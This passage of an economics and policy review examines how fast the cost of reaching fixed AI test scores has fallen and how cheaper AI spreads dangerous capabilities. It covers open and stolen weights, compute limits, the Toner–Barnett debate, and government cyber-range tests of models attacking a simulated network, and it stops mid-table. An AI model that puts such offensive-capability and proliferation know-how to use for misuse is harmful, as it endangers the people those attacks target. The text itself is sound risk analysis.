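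Ben Cottier and co-authors at Epoch AI extended the method to six tests in 2025 and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi 4, which scored higher, cost $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices imply a 27-fold fall each year. The 40-fold rate is higher because it comes from a line fitted to the prices of six models, and that line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

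The 900-fold figure has received more attention than it deserves, because it matches a line fitted to only four models and nobody observed such a fall over a full year. The line tracks the price of reaching GPT-4o's score on the same science test, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. At the other extreme, the price of matching a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 on short programming exercises fell about 9-fold a year. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work. Cottier and co-authors warned that the steepest drops were recent and might not last.

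Costs fell quickly on harder programming work too. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used two sets of coding problems, including one of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Running the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on these tasks cost about $0.60, and Meta's Llama 3.3 later did as well for $0.0014. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall each year.

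Prices per token also don't account for the long chains of intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore multiplied archived token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a whole test. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. (Hans Gundlach also led the training experiments on small transformers.)

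| Test | Yearly fall, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME, competition maths | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

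Gundlach and co-authors summarise the fall in cost as 5- to 10-fold a year. The software repair test most resembles paid work, but its interval is so wide that it includes no progress.

The columns for open-weight models help separate technical progress from business decisions, because any company can host such a model and competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After removing an assumed 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining 3-fold fall to algorithmic efficiency, which they define broadly to include better data and distillation.

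They give three reasons why their rates are lower than Cottier's: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leave out the early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and fit nearly ten times as many models per test. Both studies found that costs fell faster at higher scores. In the top band of science scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

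### The price of thought

In the most recent fixed-ability study, *The plunging price of thought*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI (2026) estimate that the cost of achieving a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to a 13-fold drop each year.

The researchers used five tests: GPQA Diamond, Mock AIME, the first three tiers of the difficult FrontierMath collection, a set of chess puzzles, and puzzles based on unfamiliar games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they found the cheapest way to reach each score on each date, including the cost of all tokens. Zhu adds that the search covered different reasoning settings and token budgets as well as different models. The method therefore assumes a customer who keeps looking for a better deal and switches immediately.

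The pace varied by subject and over time. Roodman and Bye's summary of the study reports that costs fell 50–52% a quarter for maths (16- to 19-fold a year) and 39–43% a quarter for the games (7- to 10-fold a year). According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the cost of reaching a given FrontierMath score barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. On average, the cost drops by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year), though this pattern held in only three of the five tests. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then erode, but their study did not test this explanation.

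If the log rate slows evenly between those two figures, the cost of a newly reached score falls about 37-fold in the first year and about 350-fold over two years. At a constant 13-fold a year, the cost would fall 169-fold over the same two years. The headline average therefore understates how fast the cost falls for a new ability and overstates how fast it falls for an old one.

The price per question fell even faster between o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, dropping 725-fold from $0.30 to $0.0004. Both models reached 75% on GPQA Diamond after adjusting for guessing, which corresponds to 81.25% correct answers on a four-option test. Roodman and Bye date the start of the drop to 31 January 2025 and put the interval at just under 18 months. OpenAI released only the smaller o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April, so the drop may have taken under 15 months. At the study's average rate, the price would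 fall less than 50-fold in 18 months, so this example is a poor guide to the typical rate.

Cheaper tokens were not the only cause of the drop from 30 cents a question with o3 to $0.0004 with Luna. Luna's output tokens cost $1.20 per million, so $0.0004 buys at most about 330 of them, or some 250 words. If o3 had answered as briefly, its tokens would have had to cost about $900 per million to add up to 30 cents a question, and even GPT-3's cost only $60 per million in 2021. Luna must therefore have needed far fewer tokens than o3 to get the answers right.

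### Comparison with electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing

Emberson and Roodman compare AI with four other technologies. Pplware lists the periods and yearly rates:

| Product | Period | Yearly fall in price | Log rate | AI's log rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 0.05 | 54 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 0.15 | 18 |
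| Computation | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 0.41 | 6 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 0.61 | 4 |
| AI at a fixed score | from 2023 | 13-fold | 2.56 | 1 |

The multiples in the last column are ratios of log rates. "Six times faster than computation" means that AI's price fell by the same factor in one year as the price of computation did in about six.

It is unclear whether all four comparison series are adjusted for inflation. The computation series probably is, because Epoch's rate of 0.41 a year is closer to the average of Nordhaus's inflation-adjusted rates for 1940–2001 (about 0.42) than to the unadjusted average (about 0.38). The adjustment matters more for electricity because its price fell so slowly, while US consumer prices rose by roughly 2% a year from 1892 to 1973. If the electricity series is not adjusted, adjusting both it and the AI series cuts AI's lead over electricity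 from 54 times to about 38. The multiple for DNA sequencing would stay at about four either way.

The comparison also depends on the periods chosen. The series for computation stops in 2001, before the slowdown in processors that Coyle and Hampton measured, so a longer series would probably widen AI's lead. But comparing AI's first few commercial years with averages over decades favours AI, since new products often get cheaper fastest at the start. A fairer comparison is with 1985–95, the decade of fastest decline in Nordhaus's data, when the real price of computation fell at a log rate of 0.74. AI's price fell about three and a half times as fast.

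A more basic problem is that the comparison is between the price of an input, a kilowatt-hour, and the price of an output, a correct answer. The closest historical parallel is the price of light, which fell because lamps improved and because fuel and electricity got cheaper. According to Pplware, Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that their AI price combines varied and changing services, whereas the other series follow the market prices of more uniform products. The comparison still supports the claim that AI is getting cheaper unusually fast, but its exact multiples are not very meaningful.

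### The price of the whole market

Statistical agencies need an index that covers more than the cheapest model. Zhu built one from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, and fitted a single scale of ability to scores from 64 tests. From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index, which adjusts prices for ability, fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% a year. The matched-model index, which tracks the prices of the same models over time, fell by only 0.07.

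The hedonic result splits into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − b × change in average ability

where b is again the effect of ability on the log price. The average model on sale became slightly more expensive, which contributed +0.07 a year. It also became much more capable, and that improvement was worth 0.58 a year at the market's price for ability. The sum is −0.51. Better models therefore account for the whole fall.

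The fall came in steps. Half of it happened in February 2025, when the data first included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and September 2025, when it first included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Models already on sale hardly changed in price in those months. From January to July 2026 the hedonic index did not fall. Its seven monthly changes add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year. That estimate included August 2026, when Zhu's price data switched from archived web pages to live ones. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so the switch caused much of the apparent fall. Zhu now ends the main series in July.

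Zhu also reviews a quality-adjusted OECD index that covers text, image and audio models. It fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year (0.88 in logs). The index and Zhu's result cover periods that barely overlap, so this is not a direct check on that result, but the index's annual rate of decline is within the range of Zhu's alternative estimates.

Averages like these are meaningful only if many buyers pay more than the lowest price, and apparently they do. Demirer and co-authors studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. According to Zhu, they found that models of comparable ability often sell at very different prices. Switching models takes work because, as Tom's Hardware points out, a business has to confirm that the new model is as good as its scores suggest and then trust the supplier not to raise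 the price.

### When models have seen the test

Every estimate so far depends on test scores, and a model's score overstates its ability if its training data included the test, a problem called contamination. In a fixed-ability study, contamination lets a cheap, less capable model appear to match an expensive one, so the measured fall in cost is too steep. Tom's Hardware reports that some tests in Epoch's study contained randomised elements to make contamination harder, and that costs fell faster on the tests without them. Some of the 13-fold rate may therefore come from developers tuning their models for well-known tests, though the two kinds of test also differ in other ways.

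Zhu looked for contamination in the ten "anchor" tests, which link older and newer models on the ability scale because many of both have taken them. The planned check compared models released before and after each test's publication, but nearly every model in the data is newer than seven of the ten tests. As a backup, Zhu looked for tests on which newer models did better than their overall ability would predict, and found this pattern in six of the nine anchors that could be assessed. The pattern is consistent with contamination, though models released in different years also differ in other ways.

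Removing the six flagged tests leaves the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it shrinks the measured fall in price. If ability scores are treated as exact, the estimated effect of ability on price halves, and the yearly log decline in price drops from 0.89 to 0.38. This can happen because a hedonic index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

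Zhu tried three ways of handling error in the scores, with and without the flagged tests:

| Treatment of error in ability scores | All ten anchor tests | Without the six flagged tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible scores (the main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Pulling uncertain scores towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
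| Treating the scores as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

All six central estimates show a faster fall than the matched-model rate, but two of the intervals include the possibility of no fall. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. The 40% figure is therefore best read as the middle of a range from about 30% to 60% a year, which does not include the error around each estimate.

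### Thirteenfold or 40%?

The main estimates are easier to compare side by side. The last column assumes that wages grow by 4% a year.

| Estimate | Period | What stays fixed | Yearly log decline | Yearly fall relative to wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and co-authors, Epoch AI | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | Score, price per token | 2.2 to 6.8 | 89% to 99.9% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | Score, cost of a whole test | 1.5 to 2.5 | 79% to 92% |
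| Emberson and Roodman | From 2023 | Score, cost per question | 2.56 | 93% |
| OECD | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | Quality, many kinds of model | 0.88 | 60% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Ability, price per token | 0.51 | 42% |
| Zhu, matched-model | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | The model itself | 0.07 | 10% |

Wage growth matters much only in the last row, where it makes up more than a third of the fall.

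A 13-fold annual fall in cost is a log rate of 2.56, while a 40% annual fall is a log rate of 0.51. Some of the difference comes from tracking the cheapest model instead of the whole market. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were never the best value, their estimates shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold for science and from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold for maths.

But this can't be the main reason. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of ability. It fell at 0.46 a year for models above the January 2025 median, and at 0.84 for those above the 75th percentile. Even a customer who always bought the cheapest adequate tokens in Zhu's data would have saved far less than 13-fold a year.

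Costs fell faster at the higher threshold, as in the older studies. Emberson and Roodman's average includes many scores that models had only just reached, and at that stage costs drop by two-thirds each quarter. Few of Zhu's models could have met such a threshold at the start.

The estimates also cover different periods. Zhu's index fell by 0.81 in logs in the eleven months to December 2025 and then stopped falling, so the yearly rate of decline would be much faster if the period ended in December. It ends in July 2026 instead, and probably misses most of the effect of OpenAI's price cuts on 30 July. Emberson and Roodman's data go back to 2023, when prices may have been falling faster.

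The largest remaining difference between the two methods is probably how they treat the number of tokens used per question, though nobody has measured how much of the gap this accounts for. Zhu's main index tracks the price per token, so it misses the savings when a newer model answers a question in fewer tokens. Emberson and Roodman's method counts those savings in full, and the Luna example suggests they can be large.

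Zhu tried to estimate a price per completed task but had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. The estimates ranged from a fall of 0.58 a year to a rise of 0.79, and every interval included zero. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's study over those months. Zhu's result is therefore compatible with Epoch's 13-fold rate but doesn't support it.

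Weighting models by usage may also narrow the gap between estimates by raising the lower one. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, a hedonic price index fell 7-fold a year when every model counted equally and 21-fold when Zhu weighted them by the tokens people bought (log rates of 1.94 and 3.07). The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that a simple average gives too much weight to models that hardly anyone uses.

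The 13-fold rate is the better guide for a buyer who has a well-defined problem and switches whenever something cheaper appears, while the 40% rate better describes the listed token prices an ordinary customer faces. Neither rate shows how fast the cost of open-ended work is falling. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, a reader called Mira expected that cost to fall much more slowly, because open-ended work also involves retries, checks and a person who signs off the result.

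### Paying for longer thinking

Using the best models has become more expensive, even as reaching any earlier score has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day through a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best available performance costs ten times as much as before. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task running o3 at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

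Some of the improvement in test scores therefore came from higher spending on running the models. On the science test, scores of the best-value models improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the run constant. Spending made much less difference to results on the maths and software repair tests.

Agents use even more tokens, partly because they usually have to reread their earlier work. In a preprint, Bai and co-authors tracked eight leading models as they repaired software. According to DoiT, a cloud-services company, these jobs used up to 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting or reasoning about code, and token use varied up to 30-fold between runs. The text that agents read accounted for most of the cost.

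The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI progress has become more expensive to use because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model practises on problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. According to the summary of his argument in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), the training helps mainly by making models think for longer and use more tools. Developers can spread the cost of a larger training run over all their users, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every use.

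In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts much of this. He agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often uses computation more efficiently than extra reinforcement learning. He also agrees that when such training makes new tasks possible, it does so largely by letting the model make good use of longer outputs. But he argues that the cost burden doesn't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so quickly. On FrontierMath, newer models matched older scores with much shorter outputs, according to gu-log. Denain adds that the evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is thin, and that the method has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

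If a task costs $3,000 when a model can first do it, and the cost then falls at the slowing rate that Emberson and Roodman found, the task would cost about $80 after one year and under $9 after two. Denain's reply is convincing for abilities that already exist, provided their cost falls as fast as the cost of reaching a given test score. It is less convincing for anyone who needs the newest ability immediately or needs to run it thousands of times, and Ord's concern still applies to them.

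Falling costs also complicate safety testing. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by Cottier, notes that reasoning models perform better when testers spend more on running them, but any given level of performance soon becomes cheap. A tester with a small budget may therefore miss an ability that ordinary users can afford a year later.

### Do investors pay for the fall?

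AI companies have lost a great deal of money, so investors may be partly subsidizing their low prices. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, suspected that AI's price curve would look much flatter if it included those losses. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold (2025)*, a blog post, compares the industry to a drug dealer who gives away the first dose. On this view, once customers depend on the product, its price rises and they need more of it.

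The slight rise in average posted prices and the growing number of tokens that agents use are some evidence for this view. But a constant subsidy lowers prices without changing how fast they fall. The subsidy has to keep growing to make them fall faster. If a company started by charging its full cost and subsidies alone cut its price 13-fold each year, it would be charging 8% of its cost after one year and 0.6% after two.

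A more plausible subsidy explains much less of the price decline. If providers went from charging the full cost to charging a third of it over three years, the subsidy would account for a fall of 0.37 a year in the natural log of the price, out of a total of 2.56. The underlying cost would still have fallen 9-fold a year.

Open-weight models are a useful check because the companies that host them compete on price and don't have to recover the cost of training. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year. For maths, the fall was two and a half times greater when closed models were included. Growing subsidies, shrinking profit margins or better methods at the closed laboratories could explain that difference. Some hosts of open-weight models may also sell at a loss, but that can't reduce the electricity cost of running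 a model on one's own hardware.

Posted prices can also be higher than what customers pay. Zhu's data omit discounts for large customers, for jobs that can wait and for text the model has recently processed. Actual prices fell faster than the index if those discounts grew, and more slowly if they shrank.

If a company that charged a third of its costs stopped subsidising its customers, its prices would triple. That would undo about five months of price declines if prices were falling 13-fold a year, or more than two years of declines at Zhu's rate of 40% a year.

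## How does a lower price put a dangerous capability in more hands?

When AI gets cheaper, small buyers can afford what only large buyers could afford before, and large buyers can afford something better. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described both effects for methods that let developers train with less data. Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to spending on computation.

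### One price cut, two effects

The model by Pilz and colleagues is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer invests in training, f_h converts that money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Cheaper chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a.

As progress makes training cheaper, the investment needed for a given performance falls (the access effect), and the performance that a given investment buys rises (the performance effect). Suppose the cost of training a given model falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a model that cost $9 million to train costs $1 million, and a developer who still spends $9 million can train a model that would have cost $81 million at the start.

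Pilz and colleagues compare three kinds of actor: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group with very little. A dangerous capability appears once performance passes some threshold, which at first nobody can reach. The large investor can reach it after one round of progress, and the company can after a second. After a third, the individual can too. By then the large investor is far past the threshold and may have found a second dangerous capability that nobody else can reach.

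Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. They therefore think governments should require these developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find. Overseeing a few large developers can address the most severe risks, but only for a time. Some specialised models could be exceptions. A model that predicts how viruses interact with their hosts, for example, might help a weapons programme without needing much computation.

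### How long is the wait?

A simple calculation shows how long the access effect takes. If a task costs C today, an actor can spend B, and the cost falls at a constant log rate g, then the actor can afford it after

t = ln(C / B) / g

years. The table applies this to a task that costs $10 million today. The figure is purely illustrative and does not describe any real attack.

| Budget | Wait if cost falls 13-fold a year | Wait if the fall is fast at first, then slows | Wait if cost falls 40% a year |
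|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.9 years | 0.6 years | 4.5 years |
| $10,000 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 13.5 years |
| $100 | 4.5 years | 5.7 years | 22.5 years |

The 13-fold rate is Emberson and Roodman's for test scores, and the 40% rate is Zhu's for token prices. The middle column is based on the slowdown that Emberson and Roodman found and on the assumption that after two years the cost keeps falling by 32% a quarter. Under that pattern, well-funded groups get the capability sooner than they would at a constant rate, and individuals get it later.

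If costs fall 13-fold a year, a group with ten times the budget can afford the capability only 11 months sooner. A policy that doubles an attacker's costs delays the attacker by about three months at that rate, or by 16 months if costs fall by 40% a year. Growth in the group's own budget adds to g. If the budget grows by 4% a year, in line with wages, the 2.7-year wait shortens by about two weeks and the 13.5-year wait by almost a year.

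Pilz and colleagues first assume that nobody's budget changes, but the leaders' budgets have grown. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so each new capability starts out more expensive than the last. Scher's median estimate, which includes cheaper chips, is that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls 23-fold a year. At that rate, a follower on a constant budget waits about five months longer for each successive year's frontier abilities. At the slowest rate in the training estimates, about 4-fold a year, the wait grows by ten months with each year's frontier.

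The model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods, but g is lower for followers than for leaders until secret methods spread. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrets to spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers and independent rediscovery.

### How many more actors?

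The number of actors who can afford a capability depends on how budgets are distributed. A common assumption for very unequal quantities, such as wealth, is the Pareto distribution, in which the number of actors able to spend at least x is proportional to x^(−a). A larger exponent a means that small budgets outnumber large ones by more. If the cost is C × e^(−gt), the number who can pay is

N(t) = N(0) × e^(a × g × t)

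so it grows at a log rate of a times g. Suppose ten actors can pay $10 million today and the cost falls 13-fold a year.

| Exponent a | Yearly growth in able actors | Able actors when the cost reaches $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | about 320 |
| 1 | 13-fold | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | about 320,000 |

The exponent is unknown, and it may differ between criminals, terrorists and states. It affects the number of actors who can pay far more than any input except g affects the waiting time. That number stops growing once the price falls below the smallest budgets, because everyone can then pay.

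Most people who can afford a dangerous capability would never use it to hurt anyone. If one in 10,000 would, then with an exponent of 1 the expected number of dangerous actors rises from 0.001 to 1 over the 2.7 years. As long as that share stays constant, its size affects the number of dangerous actors but not the growth rate.

### Do small budgets ever catch up?

Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost no accuracy. Pilz and colleagues note that followers catch up when leaders reach such a ceiling.

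*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that something similar happens to language models in general. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. The gap in prediction error between their models widens at first, then shrinks because extra computation reduces error by less and less. With the paper's main settings, the gap peaks about three years after $1,000 was last enough to train a leading model. With an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

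Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether the gap with the leader closes depends on how we measure ability. If a score has an upper limit, the gap always shrinks towards zero in the long run. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the score grows more slowly than ln(ln(C)), where C is computation adjusted for better algorithms. A score that grows with ln(C) grows faster than that, so the leader keeps pulling further ahead.

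Both kinds of score can describe the same model. Small developers eventually catch up with the leader on the chance of completing a one-hour task, because that score cannot exceed 100%. The leader stays ahead on the length of task that a model completes half the time, which has no obvious limit.

Fogelson and colleagues think some dangers depend mainly on crossing a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through a key step in making a weapon. More ability beyond that point adds little, so developers with small budgets may eventually be able to do nearly as much harm as those with large ones. Other dangers keep growing as ability increases, because an attacker can hit more targets and adapt better to active defenders.

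Lower prices may take longer to put long attacks within reach, because these attacks require reliability. Tucker and colleagues point out that raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the expected number of tasks it completes before its first error from 99 to 999. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. If training costs fell 23-fold a year, a developer on a fixed budget could halve the error rate about every 17 months. An attack in which hundreds of steps must all work could therefore stay out of reach for years after each step had become cheap.

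### Downloads, subscriptions and stolen weights

So far, each actor has had to train its own model. For anyone who uses somebody else's, the calculation changes to

cost of access = cheapest way to get a model + cost of running it

The price of access falls most sharply when people can download a model's weights. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of sixteen H100s. Renting those costs $72 an hour at Nebius' October 2026 price, or about $12,000 a week. If the model cost $100 million to train, publishing its weights immediately cuts the price of a week's access about 8,000-fold. Falling training costs alone would take roughly three years to produce the same drop at Scher's median rate, and six at the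 slowest rate.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI in the Global South, describes favourably how countries and organisations without AI processors can download smaller versions of AI models, run them on conventional servers and adapt them to local needs. People with malicious intentions can do the same. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when a model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its misuse for weapons or enforce its safeguards. Once a model is published, nobody can recall the copies either.

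Hosted models are even cheaper to start using, and some are free, so price is hardly a barrier. The obstacle for an attacker is the company's willingness and ability to refuse dangerous requests, spot suspicious customers and close their accounts. Small buyers also catch up faster by using models than by training them. Gundlach and colleagues reason that someone whose running costs fall tenfold can use a model ten times larger, and an efficiently trained model of that size takes about a hundred times as much computation to train.

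The cost of stealing a model has little to do with the cost of training it. Pilz and colleagues think competitors, states and major terrorist groups are the most likely to try. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and that no one has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. If a thief publishes the weights, the model becomes as available as if its developer had released it.

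Groups can also pool their computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests this would matter most if the companies that now publish model weights stopped. A thousand people with $10,000 of computing each have $10 million in total, enough to remove the wait in the example above. Slow connections between their machines would waste some of that computing power, though post-training would probably suit such networks well, according to the paper.

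### Prepare for the spread, or prevent it?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she argues that indefinitely trying to keep such abilities from spreading would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

Toner's reasoning follows from the access effect. A policy aimed at the most advanced models deals with projects that are hard to hide because they need more computing every year. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, takes less computing every year, so enforcers of a policy aimed at it would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to suspect anyone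 with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI capabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* observes that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Those controls still required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

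Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can foresee a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available. Governments could use that time to help infrastructure operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged such adaptation, arguing that limiting the spread of AI capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and also blocks beneficial uses.

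The buffer is roughly the wait in the earlier table plus any warning forecasters can give. Toner supports lengthening it through better forecasts and limited delays to open releases. It can end immediately if the weights are released early or stolen.

Advocates of non-proliferation want to track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse. Barnett, who works at MIRI, would intervene earlier, by preventing anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. Watching the few places with 100,000 processors is far easier than watching every place with a handful. Under the regime Barnett describes, governments would agree on a limit on training computation, move large clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips.

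They would also have to restrict research into more efficient AI. Suppose the limit is a hundredth of the computation that a dangerous model needs today. The waiting-time formula works for operations as well as dollars. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, the model's requirement falls below the limit after 4.2 years. If they improve 60-fold a year, the high end, it does so after 1.1 years. Barnett concedes that limits on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

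For the same reason, chip controls cause less delay than they seem to. The Chinese buyers who paid 4.7 times the international price for Nvidia systems were almost four years behind in performance per dollar. But if they can use the same algorithmic improvements as everyone else, the higher price delays their access to a given capability by only about six months to a year. Fogelson and colleagues likewise conclude that, where performance has a ceiling, such controls delay capabilities but don't cap them permanently.

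Toner and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner thinks export controls are more realistic as a way to limit who can train frontier models, and she says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control, a large part of Barnett's concern. Their remaining disagreement depends on whether society could live with a dangerous ability once it became common. Preparing is cheaper and much less intrusive if defences can be ready in time, but it isn't enough if no defence exists or if society could not recover from one attack. In those cases, the best time to act is before anyone has trained the model.

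Very fast progress is bad for both strategies. Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, that several threats could arrive together, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

### Can defenders stay ahead?

The performance effect gives more reason for hope. If the largest developers always have the best models, they can use them to find security holes before weaker models can exploit those holes. Even when performance on a task has a ceiling, these developers can afford to run many more copies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for defensive systems that learn what normal activity looks like and flag phishing emails, card fraud or malicious DNA designs, because controls cannot keep up with a technology so cheap to copy.

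Lower prices also help defenders. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, partly because frontier models are getting cheaper to run too. A company that could afford to check only its most important software for flaws may soon be able to check all of it.

Better models do not protect anyone until people use them. A security patch written by an AI system protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Tucker and colleagues expect the net effect on misuse to depend on how quickly people adopt defences, whether attackers or defenders gain more from better AI, and whether the field already favours attack.

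The growing number of attackers also raises the standard defenders have to meet. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts and nearly 100% with a thousand. Defenders would have to cut the success rate of each attempt to 0.01% to bring the overall chance back to 10%. To keep it there, they would have to reduce the success rate as fast as the number of attempts grows, which is very difficult if the number of attackers grows 13-fold a year.

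Defenders have some hope in computer security, because a software maker can search for flaws before release and one patch can protect every customer who installs it. Defence is harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Some defences also have drawbacks. For example, protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages.

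For biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues also suggest controlling what AI cannot supply, through restrictions on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders.

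## What has been measured about the cost and spread of dangerous capabilities?

Most of the direct evidence on the cost of dangerous tasks comes from cybersecurity. A tester can build a simulated network, let a model attack it without endangering anyone, and calculate the cost from the tokens used. Testing whether AI helps with biological weapons is much harder because it requires a laboratory, volunteers and a safe substitute for the dangerous work.

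### What an attack on a simulated network costs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covers a second round of tests in May. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights were about to be released. Their *UK AISI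 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first tests | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later tests | May 2026 | not given | 6 of 10 |
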